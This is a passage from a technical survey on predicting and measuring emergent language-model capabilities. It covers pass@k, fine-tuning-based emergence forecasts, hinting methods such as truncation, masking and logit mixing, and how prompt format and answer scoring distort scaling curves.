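The law failed on another part of BIG-bench, eight tasks in which the model must pick up an odd rule, such as writing dates between exclamation marks, from four examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the law predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They show that reasoning in several steps would instead make success rise more slowly, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the task and that a faster-growing one takes over at larger scale. The evidence for this is thin, because each task had only 20 questions and a more flexible curve will usually fit better.

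PassUntil works only when guesses are almost never correct, so it cannot be used with multiple-choice questions. Guessing can also be a problem with free-response questions, because at the low success rates PassUntil measures, a few guessable questions can account for most of the successes. Hu and colleagues had to remove 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", that a model would produce by accident. Success on those questions had no clear relation to model size.

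The compute needed depends mainly on the length of the answers. With 41 questions and a cap of 100,000 tries per question, Emoji Movie takes at most 4.1 million answers per model. If each answer is 100 tokens long, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP to produce them, less than 1% of its training compute. At 32,000 tokens each, a common limit for models that reason at length, the test would take more compute than training did. Even 100,000 tries are too few to measure some abilities, since the smallest models never succeeded on a few of the odd-rule tasks.

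### Pass@k

A simpler option is to fix the number of attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. In practice, evaluators draw n answers to each problem, with n larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula gives 41%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) adopted the counting formula because the first formula gives consistently low results.

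Another shortcut, converting a benchmark's average accuracy into pass@k, instead gives too high a result because problems differ in difficulty, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 1%. If it has a 1% chance of solving each problem, its pass@100 is 63%. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its pass@100 is still 1%. Measuring pass@k properly can therefore distinguish a weak ability across the whole task from a reliable ability on a small part of it, which should lead to different expectations about the next model.

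But pass@k with a large k also rewards guessing. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among those 30 values would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts.

They propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. On a harder set of probability problems, the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed versions of itself with extra reinforcement learning when k was large, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 0.025. To find weak abilities, it makes sense to set τ somewhat above the guessing rate, which would be 1/30 here.

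The choice of k can even reverse a comparison between models. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) draws 256 answers per problem and reports pass@k for five values of k from 1 to 256, because reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The effect of k also varies with scale. When Krajewski and colleagues varied k on HumanEval, the gain from extra attempts followed a power law that was steeper for models trained with more compute. A benchmark should therefore publish the whole pass@k curve, or at least state k next to every score.

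### Fine-tuning the small models

Sampling doesn't help on multiple-choice tests, where weak models score at chance. Snell and colleagues found an indirect way to predict when a score will rise above chance. Fine-tuning on more data moves the emergence point towards weaker models, an effect also seen in the work on training on the test task. Researchers can estimate where the point would be with almost no data by measuring how it moves as the amount of data shrinks.

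They measured scale by the training loss L and described the score as a flat line followed by a straight rise:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the floor, A the slope, and E the loss at which the rise begins. The position of E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + c

The constants k, α and c come from fitting both formulas together to the scores of all the fine-tuned models. Setting D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt then gives the forecast.

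Snell and colleagues tested their predictions on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the 3-billion checkpoints did meaningfully better than guessing on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) or CoLA (grammatical judgements), but both larger models did by the end of their training. Using only the 3-billion checkpoints, they predicted the loss at which each score would rise, with errors of 0.003 to 0.064 across the four tasks. They could predict successfully from models trained with less compute than the first model to beat guessing on each task: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

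They counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss. In the losses they use for Meta's LLaMA 2, the 13 and 34 billion parameter versions also differ by 0.1, and the larger one took 2.6 times as much compute to train. A prediction could therefore count as successful and still miss the emergence point by a factor of compute nearly as large as the lead time.

The predictions also depended heavily on which data were used in the fit. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random sets of examples at each data size, and using only one set per size gave an error of 0.035 or 1.557, depending on which set they used. Anyone using the method should repeat the fit with some of the data left out, and distrust a forecast that changes a lot.

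This method requires many fine-tuning runs. Snell and colleagues used six to nine checkpoints per task and fine-tuned each one once on the full data and twice on each smaller amount. This took 78 runs for MMLU and 189 for CoLA, not counting the search for good settings. The method also requires training examples, which benchmarks often lack. For MMLU, they trained on the test questions and measured accuracy on the validation set.

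The method can compare training texts with less compute than waiting for a larger model would take. A second OpenLLaMA series differed from the original mainly in its training text. A fit to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone correctly predicted that the second series would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, and therefore earlier, than the original.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a model trained on the same text would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A second estimate of the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion.

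As with the earlier fine-tuning on maths problems, it is unclear whether the training brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one. The forecast can work as long as the shift follows a regular pattern, but without an explanation there is little reason to expect the pattern to hold for a very different kind of task.

### Giving the model part of the solution

The most far-reaching forecasts so far come from hinting, which van Adrichem and colleagues introduced in November 2026. They turn one benchmark into a series of easier ones by helping the model, and they call the amount of help the hint level, H. At H = 0 the model faces the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

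- **Truncation** puts the first part of a reference solution into the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with a random selection of words blanked out. At H = 0.3 it leaves 30% of the words visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own and draws the next token from the result.

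The solutions must not contain the final answer, or the model could copy it. For two harder benchmarks, van Adrichem and colleagues had strong models write solutions and then remove the answers. When checked, 4 of 600 solutions on one benchmark and 2 of 1,760 on the other still gave away the answer.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. On GSM8K, with half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%, although the rise without hints starts only at about 10²² FLOP. More help had much the same effect as more scale, so they described both with one formula, the floored sigmoid:

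accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃))

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C is training compute, or the number of parameters for model families whose compute is unknown, and the logarithm is base 10. F is the floor, A is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and B is the curve's lower end. If B is below F, accuracy stays flat until the S-curve rises above F, where the jump begins. The fit determines all six constants.

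In this formula, raising help (H) by one unit always has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). For instance, if β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, raising H by 0.5 would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute.

Small models all score at the floor without hints, so their scores can't be used to estimate β₁, the effect of compute. Hints make β₁ possible to estimate because larger models then do visibly better than smaller ones at the same hint level. Setting H to 0 and C to the compute of a large model then gives a forecast for the original benchmark. The forecast depends on compute helping models in the same way with and without hints.

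### How well hinted forecasts work

For the main test, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP and forecast the GSM8K accuracy of the model at 10²³ FLOP. They used logit mixing with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher, and gave the teacher the reference solution and a request to solve the problem another way. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual accuracy, 25.9%. A standard S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

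A thousandfold extrapolation goes far beyond the 2.5-fold extrapolation by Hu and colleagues or the 4.3-fold one by Snell and colleagues. But the result covers only one target model on one benchmark, and it depends on repeated training runs, since the mean forecasting error triples with only one seed per budget.

Truncation and masking are easier to apply because they need only a solution and a change to the prompt, but very weak models cannot make much use of the solution text. No Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored above 12% under truncation, even when shown the whole solution. For the Delphi models, forecasts from masking were too low and forecasts from truncation were too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two.

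They also tested four families of released models on AIME, the mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Across all the families and benchmarks they evaluated, hinting reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison overstates the improvement, because a standard S-curve fitted only to scores near zero can have almost any steepness. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted nearly 100% accuracy for a model that scored 12%, an error of 88 points. Predicting zero would have missed by only 12 points, though the hinted forecast still did better, missing by 3.

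A more serious alternative is to forecast a continuous score, the loss on the reference solutions, from compute and then convert it into accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi using only small models. The forecasts were almost flat at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the relationship between loss and accuracy can't be estimated from models that all score near zero. Adding stronger models from other developers made it possible to estimate that relationship, but then small errors in the forecast loss caused large errors in accuracy. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger models to add.

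A hint can help distinguish between models that score zero only if it leaves part of the problem for them to solve. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that gives the correct answer with probability H. A model whose own accuracy is a then scores H + (1 − H) × a. All models with a = 0 have the same curve, so this hint can't show which of them is closer to succeeding. Pass@k meets this condition, and when they used it as a hint, with H = log₂ k, it generally improved on the standard curve but did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

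With logit mixing, the same H can give a smaller model a stronger hint than a larger one. A small model often spreads its probabilities more evenly, so the teacher's logits outweigh its own more easily. In the Qwen2.5 family, some small models with hints did better than larger ones. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match those of each model reduced the forecast error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8, although the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem. The problem is easy to miss, so it helps to plot accuracy against scale at every hint level before trusting a fit, because a curve that falls with scale means the hint is helping smaller models more than larger ones.

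### Ranking models at the floor

Sometimes the aim is only to rank several weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose seven models from different families that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and another seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One try per question is almost useless for ranking them. At an accuracy of 2%, the standard error over 176 questions is 1.1 points, and the best and worst models are only 1.3 points apart. To establish the true order, the researchers needed 4,096 tries per question on AIME and 1,024 on Humanity's Last Exam.

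They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. With one try per question, adding a truncation hint raised τ by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without hints, the same improvement took about five tries per question on AIME and six on Humanity's Last Exam. Masking was less reliable and gave no improvement on AIME.

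Log loss on the reference solutions requires no sampling, but it ranked the models poorly. Its τ was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, the latter slightly worse than a random order. These results suggest that log probability is unreliable as the only score for weak models, at least when they come from different families. It is more likely to work within one ladder, where the models share their training text and tokens.

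Models this weak may also lack a meaningful order. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, and two of the seven models scored 0.11% and 0.06%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking by average accuracy correlated with the ranking by pass@5 (τ = 0.62) but hardly at all with the ranking by pass@50 (τ = 0.05). Evaluators therefore have to decide whether reliability or occasional success matters before they rank the models.

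### Solutions, ladders and longer tasks

Hinting requires a correct solution to every problem, with reasoning that a weaker model can follow. Such solutions are easy to find for school mathematics but do not exist for problems that no person or model has solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build benchmarks that have reliable solutions but are still difficult for the strongest models. Another limit is that only one of their five model families, Delphi, was a true ladder.

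All their benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model receives one question and gives one answer. Many capabilities that worry developers involve long tasks with dozens of commands and responses, and repeated sampling on such tasks soon becomes unaffordable. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. The 3,000 attempts needed to detect a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost $9 million to $15 million.

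In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) adapted hinting to long programming tasks. Base models score close to zero when they attempt these tasks from start to finish, mostly because they cannot operate the tools. Yu et al. replayed successful attempts by much stronger models, running the task's tests after every change to the code. They called the step at which the tests first passed the "decisive step". They gave each base model everything before that step, let it continue up to K times, and counted the task as solved if any continuation passed the tests.

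They compared ten base models in this way with the finished models that developers had made from them. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.988 at K = 16, which is equivalent to one pair of adjacent models switching places. At K = 32 the correlation fell to 0.906, because the best models solved up to 84% of the tasks and were hard to tell apart. On tasks from another benchmark, the correlation at K = 16 was 0.952. HumanEval, which asks for single short functions, had a correlation of −0.394 with the finished models' scores.

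So a hint can reveal differences between models that cannot yet begin a long task. But Yu and colleagues ranked existing models and did not forecast the accuracy of larger ones. Starting just before the decisive step also leaves out most of the task, including finding the fault and keeping track of earlier changes. A model might write the last correction well but be unable to reach that point on its own. Starting at several earlier points would test more of the work and give a range of hint levels for fitting a law. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt for the same purpose, but they have not tried it.

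## Telling a missing capability from a bad prompt

A base model that cannot operate the tools a programming task requires will score close to zero, even if it could have corrected the code. The problem is milder on ordinary questions, where a model may know the answer but lose the mark because the prompt is unclear or the grader rejects the answer's format. If small models lose more marks this way than large ones, a benchmark with one fixed prompt format exaggerates the difference between them and can show a jump where the ability grew gradually.

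### Three answers from one set of scores

The scores in this table are invented. Two models from the same scaling ladder answer the same questions in five prompt formats that differ only in wording and layout.

| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Format D | Format E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 41% | 14% |
| Large model | 55% | 58% | 60% | 62% | 65% | 60% |
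| Gain in points | 50 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 24 | 46 |

The larger model scores 50 points higher on format A, but that gain applies only to people who already use that format. The average gain across the five formats is 46 points, which estimates the gain for people who use whatever prompt comes to mind, provided the formats are a fair sample of such prompts. The gain is 24 points when each model uses the format that suits it best, which makes this figure the closest of the three to a comparison of capability.

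Even the 24 points depend on which formats the evaluator tried. If the small model also scores 41% on new questions, it can do the task at least that often, but a sixth format might have raised its score further. The choice of format also changes where the capability seems to emerge. With a threshold of 30%, the small model passes on format E and fails on the other four, so an evaluator who used only format A would report that the capability first appears in the large model.

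A fixed prompt can also hide a jump in capability. If the grader accepts only a bare number and the larger models reply in full sentences, their scores stay at zero however good their arithmetic is.

### Layout and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. It changes capitalization, the spacing between fields, the numbering of options and the separator after a label such as "Passage", but not the words. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten formats and kept the worked examples and their order fixed. They then measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus that in the worst.

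The median spread across the ten formats was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every setting tested with Meta's LLaMA 2. The largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version. These figures are lower bounds, because testing more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it.

Prompt format also affected comparisons between model sizes. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version of LLaMA 2 led by at least 2 points in one format, the other version led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. No format is neutral, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another.

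In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the bad paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task in LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks, and 175 in BIG-Bench Hard. For 14 more tasks, they used paraphrases written by people. They tested 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters in the main experiment and four OpenAI models in a smaller one.

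Kendall's W measures how closely the model rankings agree across paraphrases. It is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. Every BIG-Bench Hard prompt included an example of the answer format, which may explain part of the higher agreement.

One pair of prompts shows what this can do to a scaling curve. The task was to write a word without a given letter, and the models were two sizes of Google's Flan-T5:

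| Instruction | 780 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter | 12% | 81% |

The first verb produces inverse scaling, and the second produces a jump in scores. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this pair because it was striking, and the scores are consistent with a test of only 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet. But the sampling error on 26 questions is about 10 points, which is far too small to explain both reversals.

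Some of this sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 paraphrased templates on each of six benchmarks. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When they had it write its answers freely and used another model to judge them, its average accuracy was 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The agreement between rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

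A model that could answer nine in ten questions appeared to be guessing when it was tested with an unfavourable prompt template and a rigid scoring rule. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based grader that recognises equivalent formulas did as well as the model judge, so a good grader doesn't have to be a language model.

Better marking does not fully remove the effect of the prompt template. Human annotators checked 300 questions, and on 27% of them the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, most of them with 7 billion parameters or more. Small base models, which make up the lower half of most model ladders, may well depend more on the template.

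### Whether larger models are less sensitive

A fixed prompt exaggerates a jump only if it lowers smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support. It tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators.

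Their measure looks beneath the final answer. They masked the words of a question and its options in every combination and recorded how the odds of the correct answer changed. From this they computed interactions, each of which is the effect that a group of words has only when all of them are present. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner. If an interaction has strength I under one template and I′ under another, its change is

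|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect switches sign. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, averaged over the strong interactions. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered the score in every model tested, and in most models the first example lowered it the most. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models.

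These results are consistent with zero-shot prompts lowering small models' accuracy the most, but the scores reflect instability rather than accuracy. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable, so a model can have a high instability score and lose little or no accuracy.

Results from studies of accuracy are less regular. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray quotation marks, extra sentences and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy each type of change caused. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the prompt format for questions about images. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) cites a result by Cao and colleagues on the chat versions of Llama 2.

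| Model family | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Average drop, points | 11.5 | 5.7 | Romanou and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 4 and 32 billion | Average drop, points | 4.6 | 3.6 | Romanou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 32 billion | Deviation across formats, points | 7.1 | 2.6 | *Unexplored flaws* |
| Gemma 3, smaller and 27 billion | Deviation across formats, points | 3.9 | 5.9 | *Unexplored flaws* |
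| Llama 2 chat, 7 and 70 billion | Standard deviation across prompts | 0.133 | 0.156 | Sadrieh |

The larger model was steadier in three of the five pairs. In the Qwen3 family, the mid-sized model, with 8 billion parameters, dropped 6.6 points, more than either the smaller or the larger one. Among frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points on average, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1, more than the largest Qwen3 model.

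The spread in a model's scores across prompt formats probably rises and then falls as models get larger. A model that fails in every format has no spread, so the spread should be small among the weakest models, widest among models that can just do the task, and smaller again among models that do it reliably. The spread would then be widest in the range of sizes where the capability emerges. A designer has to measure it at each size and can't correct for it with a figure from another model family.

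### Lettered and written-out answers

Multiple-choice benchmarks use two answer formats, and there is strong evidence that small models need the easier one, the written-out format. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model answers with a letter. In the written-out format, often called cloze, the evaluator puts each option after the question in turn and takes the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

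Written-out scoring requires only the ability to judge how likely a text is, which every base model learns in training. A lettered answer also requires the model to link its answer to the right letter, a skill researchers call symbol binding. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a model asked what colour corn is has to find the answer "yellow" and then link it to the letter beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that models differed greatly in this skill. OpenAI's Codex, which was good at it, did much better with letters than with written-out options.

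*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tracked both the lettered and written-out formats while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was training. On MMLU, the model's written-out score was above chance from early on and later levelled off. Its lettered score stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, then rose well past the written-out score. Someone who saw only the lettered score would have concluded that the model learned these subjects much later than it did. The result also strengthens the suspicion that some reported thresholds on MMLU mark the point where models learn to answer with a letter.

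In a comparison of 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the weakest eight scored close to chance on ARC Challenge when they answered with letters, but above chance when each written-out option was scored separately. The written-out format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with written-out options, partly because a model that never sees the other options can't compare them. The format also can't handle an option such as "none of the above".

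OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues propose, therefore scores every model both ways and keeps the better result. It fixes the layout and gives each task five hand-picked examples whose correct letters are balanced. It also fixes how to correct written-out scores for the length or rarity of an option. On three of its ten tasks, where the options contain unusual phrases, it uses

ln(P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"))

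The division removes the advantage of phrases that the model finds likely regardless of the question. The choice of correction depends on the task, not the model, so nobody can pick one that favors a particular system. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the standard to the OLMo 2 ladder.

Keeping the better score from two prompt formats avoids mistaking trouble with one format for a missing capability, but it can exaggerate the gain between model sizes when the better format changes. Under OLMES, LLaMA 2's score on ARC Challenge rises 13.1 points, from 54.2% at 7 billion parameters with written-out options to 67.3% at 13 billion with letters. On a public leaderboard that used written-out options for both models, it rose only 6.3 points, from 53.1% to 59.4%. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard also used more worked examples and a different length correction, but the change of format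 may account for about half of the OLMES gain.

Taking the better of the two scores also slightly raises the score expected from guessing. If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions in both formats, the better of two independent scores will average about 0.8 percentage points above chance. For a study of emergence, it is best to plot the curves for both formats and use the better score only as a summary.

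When a model answers by letter, an evaluator also needs to check which letters it chose. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026), the model Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU, which looked like a catastrophic loss of knowledge. But it had answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, so the score was almost no evidence of what it knew. Listing the options again in reverse order, as in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), exposes the same fault. Written-out scoring doesn't need that check, because the model never sees the order of the options.

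### Designing a test with several prompts

A benchmark that aims to separate the effect of scale from the effect of the prompt can proceed as follows:

1. Write down a rule that generates prompt formats, and draw the formats from it at random before testing any model.
2. Put the same questions to every model in every format.
3. Estimate how much of the variation comes from the questions, from the formats, and from formats that suit some models better than others.
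4. For a comparison of best formats, choose each model's format on one set of questions and score it on another.
5. Try the same number of formats on every model, with the same number of examples and attempts.

All the prompt formats should pose the same task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends treating a switch to step-by-step reasoning or to another kind of answer as a separate condition, because it may change what the test measures. Benchmark designers should therefore plot separate curves for answers given as letters and answers written out in full, but they can average results across different wordings.

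For one model, N questions and F formats, the uncertainty of the average score is approximately

variance = V_q / N + V_f / F + V_r / (N × F)

V_q is the variance between questions, and V_f is the variance between formats. V_r covers everything else, including formats that help on some questions and hurt on others. The V_f term does not shrink as questions are added, so a very large test in one format can give a precise result that holds only for that format.

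Suppose, to take invented values, that V_q is 0.16, V_f is 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points between formats) and V_r is 0.08. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 answers could spend them in several ways:

| Formats | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.4 points |

The same reasoning applies to the gain when comparing two models. In the earlier example, the gains on the five formats were 50, 52, 52, 52 and 24 points. Their standard deviation is 12.3, so the average gain of 46 points has a standard error of 5.5 points from the choice of formats alone, which only testing more formats can reduce.

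This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the analyst must decide which factors to treat as random samples from a larger set. On a model ladder, the prompts and questions are random samples, while the models are fixed because the aim is to compare those particular sizes. The tutorial adds that repeating one prompt with one model measures only how consistent that pair's results are.

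Messing found that the extra formats do not always help much. On MMLU, four wordings gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt terms together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, compared with about 80% for the questions. Messing therefore advises running a small pilot first, then using the rest of the budget on the largest sources of variance. In this case the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings, which roughly halved the error at the larger budgets.

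Romanou and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they attribute over half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt. Their changes were harsher and included typos, but they also measured a different quantity, how often single answers switch between right and wrong. They ran each prompt once, so their figure includes any randomness in the model's output. Sadrieh also found that the match between a particular phrasing and a particular question explained 54% of the variability of single answers on average, and over 70% on Word in Context, the task on which GPT-3 stayed at chance. Switches in opposite directions largely cancel in an average over many questions, as the last term of the formula implies. A benchmark score can therefore stay steady while individual answers change, which matters to anyone who fits a separate curve to each question.

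### Choosing the best prompt fairly

When an evaluator tries many prompt formats, the highest score is partly luck. If a model has a true accuracy of 50% in each of 240 formats, and the evaluator tests each format on a separate sample of 100 questions, the highest score will be about 64%. The best-scoring format therefore needs retesting on new questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues also recommend.

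Developers often refine a prompt on their largest model and then run it unchanged on the smaller ones, which gives the largest model an advantage. A fair comparison requires an equal prompt search for each model, though the resulting prompts may differ.

To limit the cost of testing many paraphrases on OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues tried every paraphrase on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. Sclar and colleagues used an algorithm that devotes half its search to finding the best prompt format and half to finding the worst. They searched 320 formats for GPT-3.5 at an average cost of under $10 per task.

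If the aim is to know the whole range of scores, PromptEval is more suitable. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, built it on a model from educational testing in which each format i has an ease θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

The evaluator tests only a small share of the possible combinations of format and question. At each step, the method picks one of the least-used formats, then one of the least-used questions, which keeps the sample balanced. It fits the θs and βs to the answers, fills in the missing combinations with predicted probabilities, and computes a score for every format. More elaborate versions also use the text of the formats, so that answers under one format help estimate the scores of similar formats.

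On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the range of scores across 100 prompt formats using about as many answers as two ordinary runs. For an average subject, which has 246 questions, that means about 490 answers, or five per format, instead of 24,600. The median score is easy to estimate with so few answers, but estimating the best and worst scores takes more. They found that the spread across formats was fairly small for MMLU as a whole but typically around 10 points within a single subject, so testing extra formats matters more when measuring narrow capabilities.

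The method has two limits on a model ladder. Its basic formula doesn't account for formats that work better on some questions than others, which Sadrieh's result suggests are common. It also needs some correct answers to learn from. If a small model is right 1% of the time, 490 answers will include about five correct ones, far too few to compare 100 formats. When a model scores near the floor, it is better to test a few very different formats thoroughly.

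### Examples, reasoning and tools

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show what it can do. The mildest form is rewording the prompt. Evaluators can also add worked examples, ask for written reasoning, supply tools, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model.

Adding a worked example is the easiest way to improve a prompt for a base model, because it shows both the task and the expected form of the answer. Even one example considerably raised GPT-3's accuracy on four-digit addition. Every model should get the same examples in the same order, since both the selection and the order affect scores. A zero-shot test is useful as a separate condition, but a small model's failure on it is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

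Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, can raise accuracy a great deal without making the model much less sensitive to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.38 points on average when it reasoned this way, compared with 2.79 when it didn't.

Chain of thought can also produce a jump across a series of model sizes. A small model may write a confused argument and do worse than if it had answered directly, while a large one improves. Testing each size with and without written reasoning shows whether the jump comes from the task itself or from the ability to benefit from reasoning. Both findings are useful, but they support different claims, because adding five-digit numbers in one step, for example, is a different capability from adding them with written steps.

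The same holds for tools. A model that adds correctly with a calculator has shown that it can call the calculator and copy the result. For an agent, the software around the model sets the instructions, the available tools and the loop in which it acts. Messing counts each version of this software as another prompt variant, so a result from a single version has the same weakness as one from a single wording. If the software was built around a large model's behavior, a smaller model may fail because it can't get the command syntax right.

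### In-context learning as an explanation

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that it explains most apparent emergent abilities. In their view, a larger model gets better at using examples in the prompt rather than acquiring a separate skill for each task on which its score jumps, and instruction tuning lets it do something similar when the prompt contains only an instruction.

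*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares instruction-tuned models with base models and concludes that larger models get better at using what was in their pretraining data but don't gain fundamentally new capabilities.

Some evidence supports the claim that many abilities depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers continued training a model to adapt it to another language. When the mix of languages changed abruptly, in-context learning collapsed almost completely within 2,000 training steps. The model still learned the new language, but the abilities that would normally have followed did not appear.

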